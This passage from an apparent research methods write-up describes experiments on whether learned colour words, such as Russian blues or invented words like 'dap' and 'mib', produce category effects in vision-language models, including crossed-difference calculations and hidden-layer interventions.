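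Finding no difference between languages is also ambiguous, because one network has learned them all. Knowing *siniy* and *goluboy* might affect its answers to English questions too, just as it might affect a Russian speaker who answers in English. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* found that colour descriptions in different languages were arranged most similarly in early layers. If a VLM compares colours at a stage that all its languages share, changing the prompt's language may make little difference.

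A language that shares the border with Russian, such as Ukrainian, provides a check. If a naming test shows that the model puts the border in the same place in Russian and Ukrainian, the category effects should be similar. A difference as large as the one between Russian and English would suggest that something else about the prompts was responsible. Greek is a stricter check because Ukrainian resembles Russian in script and grammar, while Greek has a different alphabet.

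The border between blue and green is another useful comparison because Russian and English both have separate words for the two colours. Suppose the category effect at the border between the two blues is 0.09 with Russian prompts and 0.02 with English ones. If the effects at the blue-green border are 0.12 and 0.05, the effect is 0.07 larger in Russian at both borders, so there is no extra effect to attribute to the Russian words for the two blues. If the effect at the blue-green border is 0.05 in both languages, the difference is specific to the two blues.

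### Teaching copies of a model different words

A stronger test is to teach copies of one model different colour words. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* proposes a similar approach for studying how learners extend new words, in which the visual encoder and the training images stay the same and only the information about categories varies.

The experimenter starts with a series of 19 colours, equally spaced for the model, and leaves colours 8 and 12 out of the training. Copies of the model learn two invented words, *dap* and *mib*. In one set of copies, colours 1 to 7 are *dap* and the rest are *mib*, so the border is at position 8. In the other set, colours 1 to 11 are *dap* and the rest are *mib*, so the border is at position 12. Only colours 9, 10 and 11 have different names in the two sets. Half of the copies in each set should learn the words the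 other way round, in case one word suits darker colours.

All the copies start with the same weights and train on the same images. They learn to name a colour, to pick the colour that fits a name, and to judge whether a name is right. The copies need to read the words as well as write them, because a word that appeared only as an answer would be little more than a response label. They should not practise matching two squares, because that could improve the skill being tested.

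A control that separates words from vision needs captions that don't reveal the answer. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) taught VLMs one invented noun for a single creature and another for several. The captions were otherwise identical, so only the images showed whether there was one creature or several. The study trained only the vectors for the new words and froze the rest of the model.

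That method would not be enough here. If the matching question does not contain the new words and nothing else in the model has changed, the model will choose between "1" and "2" as it did before. The training must therefore also change some of the language model's weights. Freezing the encoder ensures that any new effect arises in later parts of the model, and a second run with a trainable encoder can show whether learning the words changes the encoder too.

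Other copies learn the same two borders without words, using a separate output that the experimenter removes before the matching test. This training must also change the language model's weights. It should continue until these copies sort new images as accurately as the copies that learned words, because otherwise a difference in matching could reflect how well each group learned the border.

The remaining copies see the same images equally often but answer questions about the squares' sizes or positions. They show the effect of exposure to the images alone. *Mind Melds* used a similar set of groups to study how people arrange unfamiliar shapes. One group encountered nonsense names for two kinds of shape, another encountered the shapes without names, and a third had no earlier exposure.

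Practice alone can shift the borders between people's colour names. In *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations*, people practised telling apart colours close to a particular hue, and their borders then moved towards that hue. Groups that practised on opposite sides of the hue circle showed roughly opposite shifts, so simply repeating the tests could not explain the change.

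The experimenter also has to check that the copies have learned the border. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), an artificial learner named 59 of 60 new images correctly after five examples of each word, but it may just have attached the words to groups that its frozen encoder already separated. In the colour experiment, both sets of copies start with the same encoder, so the encoder's existing groups cannot explain why the category effect moves with the border.

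Training can also fail because the model has an easier cue. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot-control model on images in which a coloured square identified the task. After 15,005 training steps, the model still did not use the square, apparently because the written instructions already gave it the same information. If the captions included "dark" or "light", a copy might likewise learn to predict *dap* and *mib* without using the colour. The final naming test should therefore use new images without captions.

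### Calculating the crossed difference

The matching test uses colours 7 and 9 for position 8, and colours 11 and 13 for position 12. Each pair crosses the border in one set of copies and has a single name in the other. Suppose the copies that learned words have these accuracies:

| Pair | Copies with the border at 8 | Copies with the border at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 8 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Position 12 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

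For each pair, the experimenter subtracts the accuracy of the copies that use one name from the accuracy of the copies that use two, then adds the results:

crossed difference = (0.82 − 0.64) + (0.80 − 0.63) = 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.35

The average advantage of having two names is half of this, or 0.175 per pair. If colours 7 and 9 look further apart than colours 11 and 13, both sets of copies benefit, so the effect cancels out. If one set is better at matching in general, that raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount.

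The cancellation is only approximate when accuracy is close to 50% or 100%, because accuracy then has less room to change. Repeating the calculation with log-odds is a useful check. For these figures, the crossed difference in log-odds is 1.80, which again favours the pairs with two names.

The copies given only the images show whether the words improved discrimination across the border or worsened it within a category. If these copies score 0.70 at position 8 and 0.69 at position 12, having two names raised accuracy by 0.12 and 0.11, while sharing one name lowered it by 0.06 at each position. About two-thirds of the crossed difference would then come from better discrimination across the border.

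The copies that sorted colours without words show how much of the 0.35 effect requires words. If their crossed difference is 0.33, words add almost nothing beyond the effect of learning the categories. If it is 0.10, the remaining 0.25 depends on having learned the categories as words.

Untrained controls can reveal an effect that would otherwise be missed. When Grandison and colleagues taught people a new border among greens, an untrained group took 491 milliseconds to respond to pairs that straddled the place where the border would have been, and 472 for pairs on the same side of it. In the right half of the visual field, trained people were about equally fast on both kinds of pair. Without the untrained group, training would have appeared to have no effect.

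Another useful control is to test a position where neither set has a border, such as position 4, because a pattern around a supposed border can arise without a change of name. When Aizenman and colleagues shifted the range of colours in their game, people's judgements shifted even when every colour was green.

The experiment also needs several copies of each kind, because more trials with the same two copies would not show whether new copies would behave the same way.

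A positive result would not show which stage of processing had changed. In *Newly learned categories induce pre-attentive categorical perception of faces*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2017) found that people doing a matching task discriminated faces more accurately when the faces came from different learned categories. Grandison and colleagues found no such advantage at a learned colour border when they measured thresholds. Testing the copies with both the divided circle and the matching task would show whether the effect extends to thresholds.

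### Removing or swapping colour-word information

A crossed difference shows that learning words changed the model's answers. To test whether the model uses colour-word information while it answers, the experimenter can change that information in the hidden layers.

The first step is to find the part of the vectors that changes with the name. Darker and lighter shades differ even without names, so simply subtracting the average *dap* vector from the average *mib* vector would mix the name with the shade. Instead, the experimenter can fit

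vector at position *s* = *a* + *b* × *s* + *c* × (0 below the border, 1 above it)

where *b* describes the gradual change from shade to shade and *c* describes the jump at the border. Discarding any part of *c* that points in the same direction as *b*, then scaling the rest to length 1, gives a direction *w* for the name. The jump should be at position 8 in one set of copies and at position 12 in the other.

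If *h* is the model's vector for a square, the experimenter removes the name with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

where *h* · *w* measures how far the vector extends in the direction *w*. To swap the name, the experimenter adds back the corresponding amount from a square with the other name. If the model relies on names, giving a *dap* square the *mib* component should make the model choose the *mib* candidate more often.

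Suppose a copy scores 0.82 on a pair of shades across its border and 0.63 on a pair that shares one name. If removing *w* lowers these scores to 0.68 and 0.62, almost all of the loss is across the border, as we would expect if the model was using the name. If the scores fall to 0.68 and 0.50, the removal has probably damaged information about the shades as well.

Such damage is likely when an intervention is too broad. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) replaced some of a VLM's vectors with their average over the whole dataset, and the model became worse at answering questions about colour. This shows that the model used those vectors, but the replacement removed information about the shade as well as any colour name the vectors encoded.

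A more selective swap keeps the shade the same. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers swapped vectors between regions containing squares of the same colour, to change only the information about the squares' order. This switched the model's answer. They also found some of the order information in the vectors for the background. For colour names, an experimenter could swap vectors between two images of the same borderline shade, one that the model had called *dap* and one it had called *mib*.

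Removing a direction that belongs to other colour words is a useful control. For example, removing the direction that separates "red" from "orange" should have little effect on a model that is comparing blues. Jeon and colleagues used a similar control in image search. They improved the results by adjusting the vector for each search word, but the results became much worse when they used directions that belonged to other words. The experimenter should also repeat the divided-circle task after removing *w*, because a rise in the model's thresholds would show that the intervention has affected vision.

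Swapping may have a weak effect even if names are important. Chakraborty and colleagues swapped the vectors for two objects in M²BIND and found the smallest effect when the prompt combined Mandarin and Arabic. They suggest that the two vectors were less distinct in that case, so exchanging them changed less. The effect also peaked at about layer 15 when the prompt was in one language and at about layer 20 when it mixed two, so testing only one layer could miss it.

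When the model has written a description, the experimenter can directly block its access to the colour words. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls this an attention knockout because it blocks the attention links that carry information from one token to another. Later tokens may already contain information from the colour words, so the experimenter has to block their links to those words too. As a control, the experimenter can block the same number of other words.

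### From results to conclusions

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. An estimated crossed difference of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04, makes an effect of 0.10 very unlikely. The same estimate with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17 does not rule out an effect of that size. The experimenter should decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter.

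| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is close to 50% or 100% for every pair | The colours are too hard or too easy to match, so the test cannot detect a category effect |
| Accuracy can rise or fall, the naming border is clear, and the confidence interval excludes effects that matter | Any effect of names in this model and task is too small to matter |
| The encoder alone shows the same category effect as the full model | The prompt is not needed to explain the effect; uneven spacing, visual learning or training captions could be the cause |
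| The effect appears after a description in colour words but not after an immediate answer, numbers or filler | Written colour words cause the effect |
| Filler produces the same effect as a description in colour words | Extra computation is enough to explain it |
| The effect appears when a second model has only the description, but not when it also has the image | Words can produce the effect, but the image corrects it |
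| A wrong colour word changes the answers, but an immediate answer without it shows no category effect | The model relies on names that it receives, but there is no sign that it names the colours silently |
| Russian and English differ equally at the border between the two blues and at the blue-green border | Something else about the prompt language explains the difference |
| Russian and English differ only at the border between the two blues, and Greek resembles Russian | Colour words are a plausible cause, but the invented-word experiment is a stronger test |
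| Copies that learned words have a larger crossed difference than copies that sorted equally well without words | Learning the categories as words has an effect of its own |
| Both kinds of copy have the same crossed difference | Learning the categories is enough, with or without words |
| Copies name new colours correctly but have a crossed difference close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval | The model learned the words, but they had little or no effect on matching |
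| Copies cannot name new colours correctly | The training failed, so the matching results do not test the effect of words |
| Removing colour-word information lowers accuracy only across the border | The model uses that information when it answers |
| Removing it lowers accuracy equally for all pairs | The intervention may have damaged visual information, so the cause remains unclear |
| Removing it has no effect, although the crossed difference is large | Learning the words may have changed the comparison permanently, or the intervention may have missed the relevant layer or direction |
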